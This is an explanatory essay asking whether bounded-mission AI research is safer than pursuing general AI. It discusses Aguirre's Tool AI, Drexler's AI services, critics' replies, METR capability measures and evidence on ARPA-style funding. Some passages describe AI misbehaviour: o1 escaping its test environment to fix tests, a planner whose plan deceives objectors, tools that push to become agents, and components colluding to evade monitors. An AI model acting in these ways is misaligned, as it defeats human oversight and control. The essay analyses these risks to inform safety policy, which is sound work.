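# Would aiming AI research at bounded missions reduce risk compared with pursuing generality?

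## What does it mean to aim AI research at a bounded mission?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to do a task, instead of following a programmer's step-by-step instructions. Some developers want to solve a stated problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein, keeping a power grid in balance or proving a class of theorems. Others want to build a machine that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that four of the leading developers, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all started with the specific goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

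A bounded mission is a research goal limited to a stated problem, with a measure of success and usually a deadline. Some researchers, companies and governments want more AI research to take this form, partly to reduce risk. Critics of the race to AGI fear that very capable general systems could escape human control, give dangerous skills to anyone who asks, or draw states into conflict. A program that only predicts protein shapes cannot manipulate its operator or copy itself to another computer. Supporters of bounded missions argue that enough programs like this could provide most of the benefits of AI with much less of the danger. Aguirre thinks the lost benefits would be surprisingly small, though he accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer.

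### Programme, system and deployment

"Bounded" can describe a research programme, the system it produces, or the deployment of that system. A programme is bounded when its funders fix a goal, a metric and a deadline. Agencies on the ARPA model do this, with term-limited directors who design, select and actively manage projects toward a mission. A system is bounded when its abilities are limited to a particular domain. A deployment is bounded when the operator restricts which questions the system may answer, which data and tools it can reach, and which actions it may take without a person's approval.

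Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose language model and sells it to hospitals as a medical assistant. The company instructs the model to discuss only clinical matters and adds a filter to block everything else. These limits bound the deployment but not the system, because the same model can still write software, draft a contract or explain a chemical synthesis, and a user can reach those abilities by getting around the filter. The research behind the model wasn't bounded either, since its developer wanted it to be good at everything.

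A developer with an unbounded ambition can run a bounded project and get a bounded system from it. DeepMind describes its mission as solving intelligence and then using that "to solve everything else", but its AlphaFold system only predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It would do nothing else even if an operator put it on the open internet with no rules. The research also had a specific goal, with a score that outsiders could check by comparing the predicted shapes with those measured in experiments.

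A programme can also have a goal, a metric and a deadline and still put its money into generality. For example, a government could set up a five-year programme to halve the outages on a power grid, and its contractors could hit the target by using general-purpose AI.

So a limit in one place does not guarantee a limit in the others, and the limits differ in strength. A restriction on deployment lasts only as long as the operator enforces it, whereas an ability the system lacks stays missing even if someone steals the system, at least until the thief trains it further. A funder directly controls only the programme, but much of the safety argument depends on limits in the system, and how reliably a bounded programme produces a bounded system is an open question.

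### Specialised, narrow and general-purpose

Almost all modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical structures with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. To train a network, developers choose a score, such as the share of pictures it labels correctly, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise that score. Aguirre thinks developers could probably construct such a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that people can do, and train a system to outperform them.

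A specialised system is one that developers build or train to perform well in one domain. It is also narrow if it lacks strong abilities outside that domain. A general-purpose system is competent across most kinds of mental work, including tasks nobody built it for. People often use "specialised" and "narrow" interchangeably, which caused no problems for older AI because systems such as chess programs were both.

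The difference started to matter with foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Developers often adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller, more specific set of data. A model fine-tuned on radiology reports is specialised for radiology, but it can probably still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a passable contract.

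A narrow training task does not guarantee a narrow system either. Some people have called language models narrow AI because they learn largely by predicting words. Aguirre considers this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. A job that sounds like one task, such as driving, can also require broad knowledge. Fairly small systems drive fairly reliably, but Aguirre observes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to become as reliable as safety demands.

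Bounded missions are linked to safety because narrow AI is more predictable than general-purpose AI. A top chess program may play moves that no human would foresee, but it will only play chess. In Aguirre's terms, the results of narrow AI can surprise its makers, but its scope (the domains it works in) and its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) stay as designed. With general-purpose AI, all three can surprise them. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

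An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. Passive systems, at the other end of the spectrum, supply information and leave any action to the user. Being an agent is separate from being general. For example, a bot that bids in online auctions acts on its own, but only in a narrow domain.

### Where Aguirre draws the line

People usually explain AGI as AI at "human level". Aguirre finds two faults with this. People differ enormously in their ability at any given task, so there is no single human level to reach, and an AI can be far above people at some tasks and well below them at others. His alternative is to define AGI by three properties that must all be high at once: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI would have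 all three at or above the level of top human experts. When he wrote, in March 2025, only humans combined them, and it is at this triple intersection that he locates the most acute risk. His examples fill in most of the space around it:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | low | low | high |
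| Self-driving car | high | low | high |
| Capable but limited personal assistant | high | high | low |
| Passive "oracle" that only answers questions | low | high | high |
| Full AGI | high | high | high |

Aguirre would like people to build what he calls Tool AI, which helps people with tasks and does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He does not claim that Tool AI is harmless. He compares it to a chainsaw, and AI that combines all three properties to a pet tiger. He thinks systems with two of the properties would take major efforts to manage, and he proposes the heaviest legal liability for systems with all three.

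Tool AI is a wider class than narrow AI. An oracle that answers expert questions in every field counts as a tool, and it is about as general as a system can be. Aguirre would also let people combine several limited components into a general and capable system, provided that humans can monitor it. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services, which each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time, is a well-known version of that idea. Advocates of bounded missions and advocates of Tool AI may therefore disagree about what to build next. A bounded mission mainly limits generality, so a programme could meet its target with a system that is highly autonomous and superhuman in its one domain.

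Aguirre says in a note that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the other two, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. As possible remedies, he mentions training systems with deliberately limited planning ability and engineering oracles that avoid questions about what to do. If the properties do rise together, a developer whose system falls in one of the table's two-property rows has to work to keep it from gaining the third.

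### The position in December 2026

The strongest AI systems today are general-purpose agents. A user gives the system a job, and it plans the work, uses software tools, checks the results and tries again. These systems are also improving fast. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

A model's time horizon is a length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its collection and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. It gives the AI model six independent runs at every task. Then it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

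p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. A model's success rate can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

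METR's first estimate, in March 2025, put the time horizon of the leading models at roughly 50 minutes. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a larger collection, with tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months.

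These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary greatly across domains. Each task is also self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

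The time horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the doubling time seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

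A more serious doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, when the models were asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a description of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to doubt that general systems are improving quickly, since Naam also calls their real-world abilities impressive.

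AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied this inside Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also reports that AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

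For anyone planning a bounded programme, the pace of improvement matters at least as much as the current level. Three years is an ordinary length for a research project. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times in that period and become about 500 times as long. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a team starting on a specialised system now has to consider what general systems will be able to do by the time it finishes.

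### Five conditions

For bounded missions to reduce the risk from advanced AI, five things would have to be true.

1. Missions change what researchers build. A goal and a metric might alter only the wording of grant applications, and then the same general systems would come out under another label.
2. Strong systems can be narrow. AlphaFold is an encouraging case, and it needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Language models and self-driving cars are less encouraging, because there good performance on one task brought in, or called for, a great deal of general knowledge.
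3. Narrow systems can compete with general ones, in quality and in cost, on the work that people will pay for. The commercial pull is toward generality: as Aguirre notes, the maker of a general system does not have to choose a sector and can try all of them at once.
4. Narrow systems are safer than the general ones they would replace. This does not follow from the definition. Aguirre himself would put an expert virology system under stricter regulation even if it were narrow and passive.
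5. Developers keep to narrow systems, including when a rival does not, and when a general model would get them to the target sooner.

These conditions are linked. Developers will need little persuading to keep building narrow systems if those systems compete well. If they fall behind, every developer who sticks with them will be at a disadvantage, and the proposal will depend entirely on rules and agreements that can hold rivals to the same limits.

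## What is the argument for AI services instead of a general agent?

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case for building many bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of about 200 pages for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that a large enough collection of AI services could do everything people want from a general agent. If he is right, developers would give up very little by building only bounded systems, and few would need a law to make them do so. The debate over whether advanced AI could remain a tool predates his report.

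### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the proposal at length. Karnofsky divides a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates from its data which action would do best on some measure. A tool then displays that action, with likely consequences and alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all modern software, so they can choose to build only the display. Google Maps doesn't score whether drivers follow its route, so nothing in its design favors tricking them into taking it. Karnofsky expected a general AI built this way to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. His definition of a tool is stricter than Aguirre's, which allows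 some autonomy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A driving route has only a few consequences that anyone cares about, but a plan to cure a disease has countless consequences, and a program that summarises it has to pick out the ones worth mentioning. To do that, the program needs information about what people value, and getting that information into a machine is much of the difficulty of building a safe agent.

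Readers of Karnofsky's post discussed the same worry in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?*. One of them considers a program that has to get rid of a patient's disease and does it, at no cost, by printing a report so frightening that the patient commits suicide. The commenter thinks only an agent would do this, because a tool would search for the best answer without also searching for the wording that has the most effect. That is a reasonable reply, but it means Karnofsky's proposal requires developers never to reward a system for how people react to its answers, as they do when they train chatbots on users' approval.

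By Gwern's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a question-answering oracle is easy to confine and that people can easily check some of its answers. But an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, or act to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Tools are risky at the first of Karnofsky's steps, because a powerful enough search for plans will come across "creative" and dangerous ones, whether or not the program can carry them out. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan makes the best use of whatever the tool's owner has, including the tool itself. If the tool is a very capable AI, it may well recommend letting it act as an agent.

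Gwern thinks that even a safe tool would lose out to agents, and one of his two reasons is economic. If a human reviewer takes up a fraction f of the time each decision needs, faster software can never speed up the process by more than a factor of 1/f. For example, if staff account for half the delay at a trading firm, faster software can at most double the firm's speed while they stay involved. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later the humans mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

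Gwern's other reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A neural network does better if it can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute. Training goes faster if the algorithm chooses which examples to learn from. An experimenter who looks at results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the trials that a fixed plan would need. Gwern also argues that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

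Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. A translation program that concentrates on the relevant words of a sentence is making choices in this sense, but it still only turns text into text. A developer can also automate the choice of training examples and still sell a tool, because that choice happens during development. But a pure tool cannot gather information as it works, for instance by running a test and deciding from the result what to try next. Gwern's argument is strong for software engineering and laboratory science, because a lot of the work in those fields depends on this ability.

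### Drexler's argument, step by step

Drexler bases his model of advanced AI on the way developers actually make AI systems, through research and development. They choose a problem, define a range of possible programs and an objective, and use an optimisation method to find a program that does well. The result is a product for a known purpose, which its makers can test at length before release. Developing AI this way is meant to remove the risk that a powerful system arrives with aims that nobody chose or checked. Drexler thinks that most earlier writing about advanced AI started from the wrong model, an idealised human decision-maker with superhuman intelligence who acts to bring about the best possible future.

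The next step is to automate AI research itself, task by task. If advances in AI can speed up every human task, they can also speed up the parts of AI research that still need people. By 2017 researchers were already using AI to tune training settings and design parts of neural networks, though people still had to define which designs the search would cover. Drexler wants to avoid an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself until nobody understands or controls it. In his version, improvements go into a shared stock of algorithms and tools, and stable systems build other stable systems. Progress could still be extremely fast. Shah (2019), in a summary of Drexler's report, points out that basic AI research could run without human involvement and still produce an intelligence explosion.

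Drexler's answer to instrumental convergence is to bound each service. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help it succeed later. A system with two seconds to translate a sentence gains nothing from either. A highly intelligent system can also have a goal that ends in two seconds, so more intelligence doesn't change this. Drexler adds that optimising a system hard for a bounded task focuses it on that task. In Shah's analogy, engineers who optimise for speed get a racing car and engineers who optimise for carrying passengers get a bus, and neither group gets a vehicle that does everything.

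A service can still know a great deal. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a translation system that has learned history, chemistry and human psychology because they improve its translations. Mathematically, it is still a function from one string of characters to another. Such a system has broad knowledge even though its task is specialised, so its safety depends heavily on what its operators ask it to do and what they connect it to.

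That is why Drexler also proposes barriers around the services. Developers can freeze a system after training so that it stops learning in use. They can control which information reaches each service and how the services communicate. For important decisions, several systems can propose solutions while others check them for flaws. These measures are meant to guard against hidden abilities and collusion. Even when nobody can interpret how a component works internally, people can often tell from its inputs what information it could contain, and components that colluded would have to evade others designed to expose them.

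A fixed set of services would leave gaps, because people keep thinking of new tasks. To fill them, Drexler proposes a service that develops new services, by training new systems or combining existing ones. The collection is then general, even if no single service is. He calls it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, and says in the talk that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. Some products would still be agents, but with bounded jobs, such as self-driving cars. The argument is that a company that can get every ability as a service has little reason to build something riskier, such as an unstable agent that modifies itself.

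Drexler acknowledges that AI services would still leave serious risks. Criminals and aggressive governments could use them, companies could build addictive products with them, and someone could use them to develop the general agent he considers unnecessary. He also wants more research on how to stop a system of services from behaving like an agent. But he thinks problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, so the remaining question is how people will use them.

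### Would a single system win anyway?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Shah and Ngo (2019) both expected services to come before AGI but doubted that services would stay ahead. Shah based his doubt on the record of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, and increasingly in robotics, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. He expected a single general agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

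Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service could pass that impression on to a "writing" service. Ngo accepted that an AGI might consist of modules, but he objected to having people specify what each module does, because learned structures tend to outperform designed ones. If the modules needn't perform tasks that people recognise, then each lobe of the human brain also counts as a service, and we can no longer infer anything about a system's safety from calling it a service.

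People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need the same faculties, building one system that has them is probably more efficient than building each service separately, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining.

Long projects are another difficulty for Drexler's proposal. Something has to choose the services, monitor the plan and revise it when circumstances change. Ngo thinks this overseer would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and would have to run without the time limit that made ordinary services safe. Drexler could divide the overseer's job among bounded services too, but Ngo says it is an open question whether that arrangement can compete. Ngo doesn't expect people to keep the overseer's job, because once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has reason to put the AI in charge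 and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Wei Dai, another critic, asked in the comments on Shah's summary about a bounded service that writes plans. Its plan could deliver a cure for cancer on time and within budget but involve deceiving everyone who might object. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then be in the plan, where people could find them more easily than in the planner. This is the same as Karnofsky's display step, and it only protects people if someone reads the plan. Dai had in mind a hurried developer who sends the plan straight to a machine.

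Despite this, Ngo thought a superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. He still thought safety researchers should concentrate on the agent, because modest progress on a large risk can reduce total risk more than great progress on a small one. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5. He and Drexler disagree mainly about competition, and much less about which design would be safer.

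### Drexler's restatement for language models

Drexler published his report just before OpenAI released GPT-2, which first showed many people how much a language model could do. Matthew Barnett objected in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) that the report had neglected foundation models. He had read it as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general language models would become, though he thinks the broader picture holds.

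Drexler argues that general models came first because AI companies had money but lacked access to experts. A good specialised model needs experts to select the data and judge the results, and those experts work in hospitals, universities and engineering firms. It was easier for AI companies to train one large model on everything. Drexler expects this to change as AI helps cardiologists or materials scientists build their own models.

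His economic argument rests on the way training costs grow. The computation C that a model needs is roughly proportional to its number of parameters N (the adjustable weights) times the amount of training data D. The best amount of data grows in proportion to N, so

C ∝ N × D ∝ N²

The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total, and each would be much cheaper to run. But by the same formula, they would also need 10 or 100 times as much training data in total. Someone would have to find that data, because models that share most of their data will learn many of the same things, which wastes much of the extra capacity. Drexler acknowledges that the calculation covers only computing costs.

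In the restated account, a large general model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and assigns work to smaller specialised systems, so generality becomes one more specialised role. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His evidence that the whole industry is moving this way is weaker, because it comes from an AI-written summary that he did not check. He asks readers not to cite its details.

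*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which ties together two years of Drexler's essays, extends the idea to projects as large as a space programme. Competing models would draft plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out bounded pieces, and other systems would monitor the results. Drexler had already claimed in January 2025, in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, that people can be safe without trusting AI systems smarter than themselves. The structure is supposed to provide the safety, as it does in an organisation where no employee can act unchecked.

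Drexler returned to the question of motives in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks. In his view, a model can reason about self-preservation without having it as an aim. He concedes that the title leaves out important qualifiers, and he counts reward hacking, deception by models and human misuse among the real risks. He sees these as problems for engineers and governments to solve rather than inevitable results of high capability.

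### How the forecast has held up

Drexler was right about a lot. AI is speeding up AI research one task at a time, through code and experiments, without any single model having to rewrite itself. Developers still mostly train a model first and then deploy a frozen version. The jobs people give to agents usually have an end, and systems with many components are common.

Drexler was wrong about where general ability would come from. In his 2019 report, he treats AGI, unlike CAIS, as requiring conceptual breakthroughs, and one section is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Developers instead built general-purpose agents from language models, using more computation and further training. In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's post had already observed that the trend was toward one large, unified system. A developer who wants a team of agents today can give every role to the same general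 model with different instructions. Shah and Ngo anticipated this better than Drexler did, Shah with his point about learning whole tasks and Ngo with his about shared faculties.

Demand for agents has also been much stronger than Drexler expected. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern had predicted this on economic grounds. Drexler can fairly answer that he was mainly arguing against an agent with open-ended goals that transforms itself, and that today's agents mostly do bounded jobs. General systems have turned out to be quite well suited to bounded tasks, which neither side of the 2019 debate had made central to its case.

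A bounded job may not keep an agent's behaviour within bounds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how o1, an OpenAI model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. They take this as a sign that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. The incident doesn't show that o1 had any lasting goal, so it doesn't refute Drexler's claim about motives. But it does show that a system given a task with a clear end can still use methods nobody approved, so someone has to limit what an agent does as well as how long it works.

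Drexler's advice about deployment has held up better than the rest of his case. He recommends giving a capable model a limited job, limiting its access and having other systems check its work, all of which an operator can do with a general-purpose model. His expectation that specialised development was the natural route to broad abilities would have favoured bounded research, but it has done badly so far. Drexler writes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that safety through limits on development is becoming less promising, since cheap specialised systems and good coordination could put risky abilities within reach of unmonitored developers.

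### Dropping AGI as a goal for other reasons

Some arguments against pursuing AGI don't depend on agents being dangerous. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal leads to bad science and that too few people had a say in choosing it.

One objection to pursuing AGI is that the term has no agreed meaning, though its popularity suggests that it does. OpenAI's public definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A vague goal also makes experiments weaker, because almost any result can seem to support a claim if the researcher never says what would count against it. A definition of intelligence also always includes a judgment about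 which abilities are worth having, even when researchers present it as purely technical.

Another problem, which they call "generality debt", is that developers appeal to a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "General" can refer to the variety of a system's tasks, inputs or goals, among other things, and most papers don't specify which. Putting off the decision causes problems in testing, because engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a system that is supposed to work in every environment has no standard conditions.

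Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and involve more disciplines and more of the people AI affects. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, though they credit some recent attempts at one. They think people embrace AGI largely because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term now carries too much hype for careful definitions to fix. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the disagreement over what AGI means and calls for specialisation.

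Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly call for better reasons for building AI systems, whereas the argument from catastrophe is for limiting what those systems can do. Their case would hold even if AGI were perfectly safe, or impossible, but it doesn't establish that specific goals are safer, since researchers could meet many of those goals with one general-purpose model.

They are also wary of scores, which bounded missions depend on. Researchers win attention and money for topping a popular benchmark, even though a high score is often a poor guide to how well a system works in practice, for example because the test questions have leaked into its training data. A mission to reach a certain score could give researchers the same incentive, however specific the mission was.

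## Does tightly specified funding change what researchers produce?

Suppose a government funds a programme to build AI that runs power grids, and three years later several good grid controllers exist. Researchers may have produced more work in total than they otherwise would have, and some may have moved to power grids from other subjects. Work elsewhere, for instance on general-purpose agents, may also have fallen. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only a fall in work outside the mission would slow the development of the systems that critics of the race to AGI fear.

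Economists have studied directed funding mostly in defence, medicine and energy. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, though some of the analogies are close.

### How an ARPA-style programme works

The US Department of Defense founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to avoid further surprises. The agency, now called DARPA, had a budget of about $3 billion and roughly 100 programme managers in 2018. Other parts of the US government have copied it, including the Department of Energy, which runs ARPA-E. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) finds that both agencies have administrative flexibility and give their programme directors a lot of authority.

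Each programme at ARPA-E starts with a director, a scientist or engineer whom the agency hires for three years, usually from a university, a company or another part of government. The new director looks for a problem worth funding by talking to researchers and firms, holding workshops and searching for "white space", meaning areas of need where a targeted investment could make a difference. The director then pitches the idea to the agency's leadership. This whole process can take 18 months, so most directors create only one programme.

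Calls for proposals often include a technical target. In 2010, ARPA-E's GRIDS programme asked for new ways to store electricity. Applicants could choose the technology, but the programme would only fund teams that could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. A programme like this might give ten teams $3 million each.

Most public funders rank proposals by expert reviewers' scores. DARPA's managers can choose projects without outside reviews, and ARPA-E's directors treat reviews as advice. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who co-wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, analysed ARPA-E's internal data for 2009 to 2015. About half of the funded projects would have been rejected if ARPA-E had relied only on average scores. Reviewers also disagreed more about the projects the directors chose, which could be a good sign because reviewers tend to give novel ideas lower scores.

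Directors put teams together too. DARPA's Robert Taylor gave the contract for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to an assembled team that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He chose it over Raytheon, a large defence contractor, because he thought it was a better cultural fit.

Once the work begins, the director gets a progress report every quarter and can change a project's milestones, budget and deadlines, or cancel it. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with good ratings were likely to get bigger budgets, while those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Directors extended projects more often than they cut them short. So ARPA-E's directors do use their powers, but testing whether this improves the research would require comparing these projects with similar ones whose funder left them alone.

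Active management could do more than any other part of the funding model to keep an AI project within bounds. If a team funded to build a grid controller starts building a general-purpose agent, its director can cut the budget. But milestones normally measure progress toward the target, which a general-purpose agent could also reach, so the director would need another milestone that limits what the system can do. Someone would also have to keep enforcing that limit, because a director who spends 18 months on design will probably leave before the three-year projects finish.

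### Does AI fit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only research with a mission that has measurable goals, including smaller goals along the way. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, would qualify, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. By this standard, a mission to reduce grid outages qualifies, but a mission to build AGI does not, at least while people disagree about what AGI is.

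The technology should also be young. As researchers put more effort into a technology, its performance tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The ARPA model works best near the bottom of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it.

Finally, some barrier must keep private firms from doing the work or bringing it to market. In energy, an inventor often needs a lot of capital for a demonstration plant and has to compete with established suppliers from the start. In drug development, by contrast, large companies routinely buy promising drugs from start-ups and take them through the later trials.

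General-purpose AI is a poor fit for this kind of funding. It is improving fast after enormous effort, so it is well past its early stage, and companies need no encouragement to work on it. Bounded problems vary in how well they fit. AI for power grids has measurable goals and faces the energy industry's usual obstacles, but a team that adapted an existing language model would be extending an established technology. New methods for making strong systems that stay narrow might be a better fit, since they are less developed and companies have little reason to work on them.

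This limits what an ARPA for AI could do about risk. Congress told ARPA-E to work in areas that industry "is not likely to undertake" by itself. An agency that follows this rule will add research that companies neglect but have little influence over the research they already do.

### Open and tightly specified calls

The best evidence on how precisely a funder should describe what it wants comes from the US Air Force's research programme for small businesses. The Air Force had long asked firms for particular technologies, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018, it began running open competitions alongside these, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.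 Rathje works for the Air Force.

They compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Evaluators score each proposal independently and the available budget determines the cutoff, so firms just above and just below it should be much alike apart from the award. In simplified form, their model is:

Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls

Y is an outcome, such as whether the firm later gets a military contract outside the programme. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for open competitions and 0 for conventional ones. A conventional award therefore has an effect of β₁, and an open award has an effect of β₁ + β₂. For later military contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and β₂ was 20.0 points, so an open award raised a firm's chance of a contract by 11.4 points, or 69% of the average rate.

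| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | no significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | no effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | no effect |
| Another award from a small-business research programme | no effect | positive, weakly significant |

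Open awards were worth about $50,000 and conventional ones about $150,000, so extra money does not explain the difference. The open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so Howell and colleagues checked whether the type of applicant explained the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to the conventional programme before the open one, an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points.

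In another check, Howell and colleagues used only conventional competitions, going back to 2003. They measured how much the proposals in each competition differed from one another, reasoning that a looser topic draws more varied ideas. Winners in the looser competitions went on to produce more and better patents. In the tightest competitions, winning reduced later patenting.

These are strong results about small firms, though the margins of error are wide and the outcomes are mostly commercial. A firm's later contract may also be for a different technology from the one that won the award. Nobody assessed whether the conventional winners solved the problem the Air Force had set. Howell and colleagues would answer that a solution is no use to the military until a further contract puts it into service.

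Specifying a topic sometimes works. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, cite earlier work by Howell on the Department of Energy's version of the same programme, where early awards roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. The energy topics were looser than the Air Force's, and more of the awards went to firms that had not won recently. ARPA-style calls that set a cost target also leave inventors freer than a request for a particular coating does, because inventors can propose solutions the funder did not expect. The Air Force results are therefore stronger evidence against detailed specifications than against missions.

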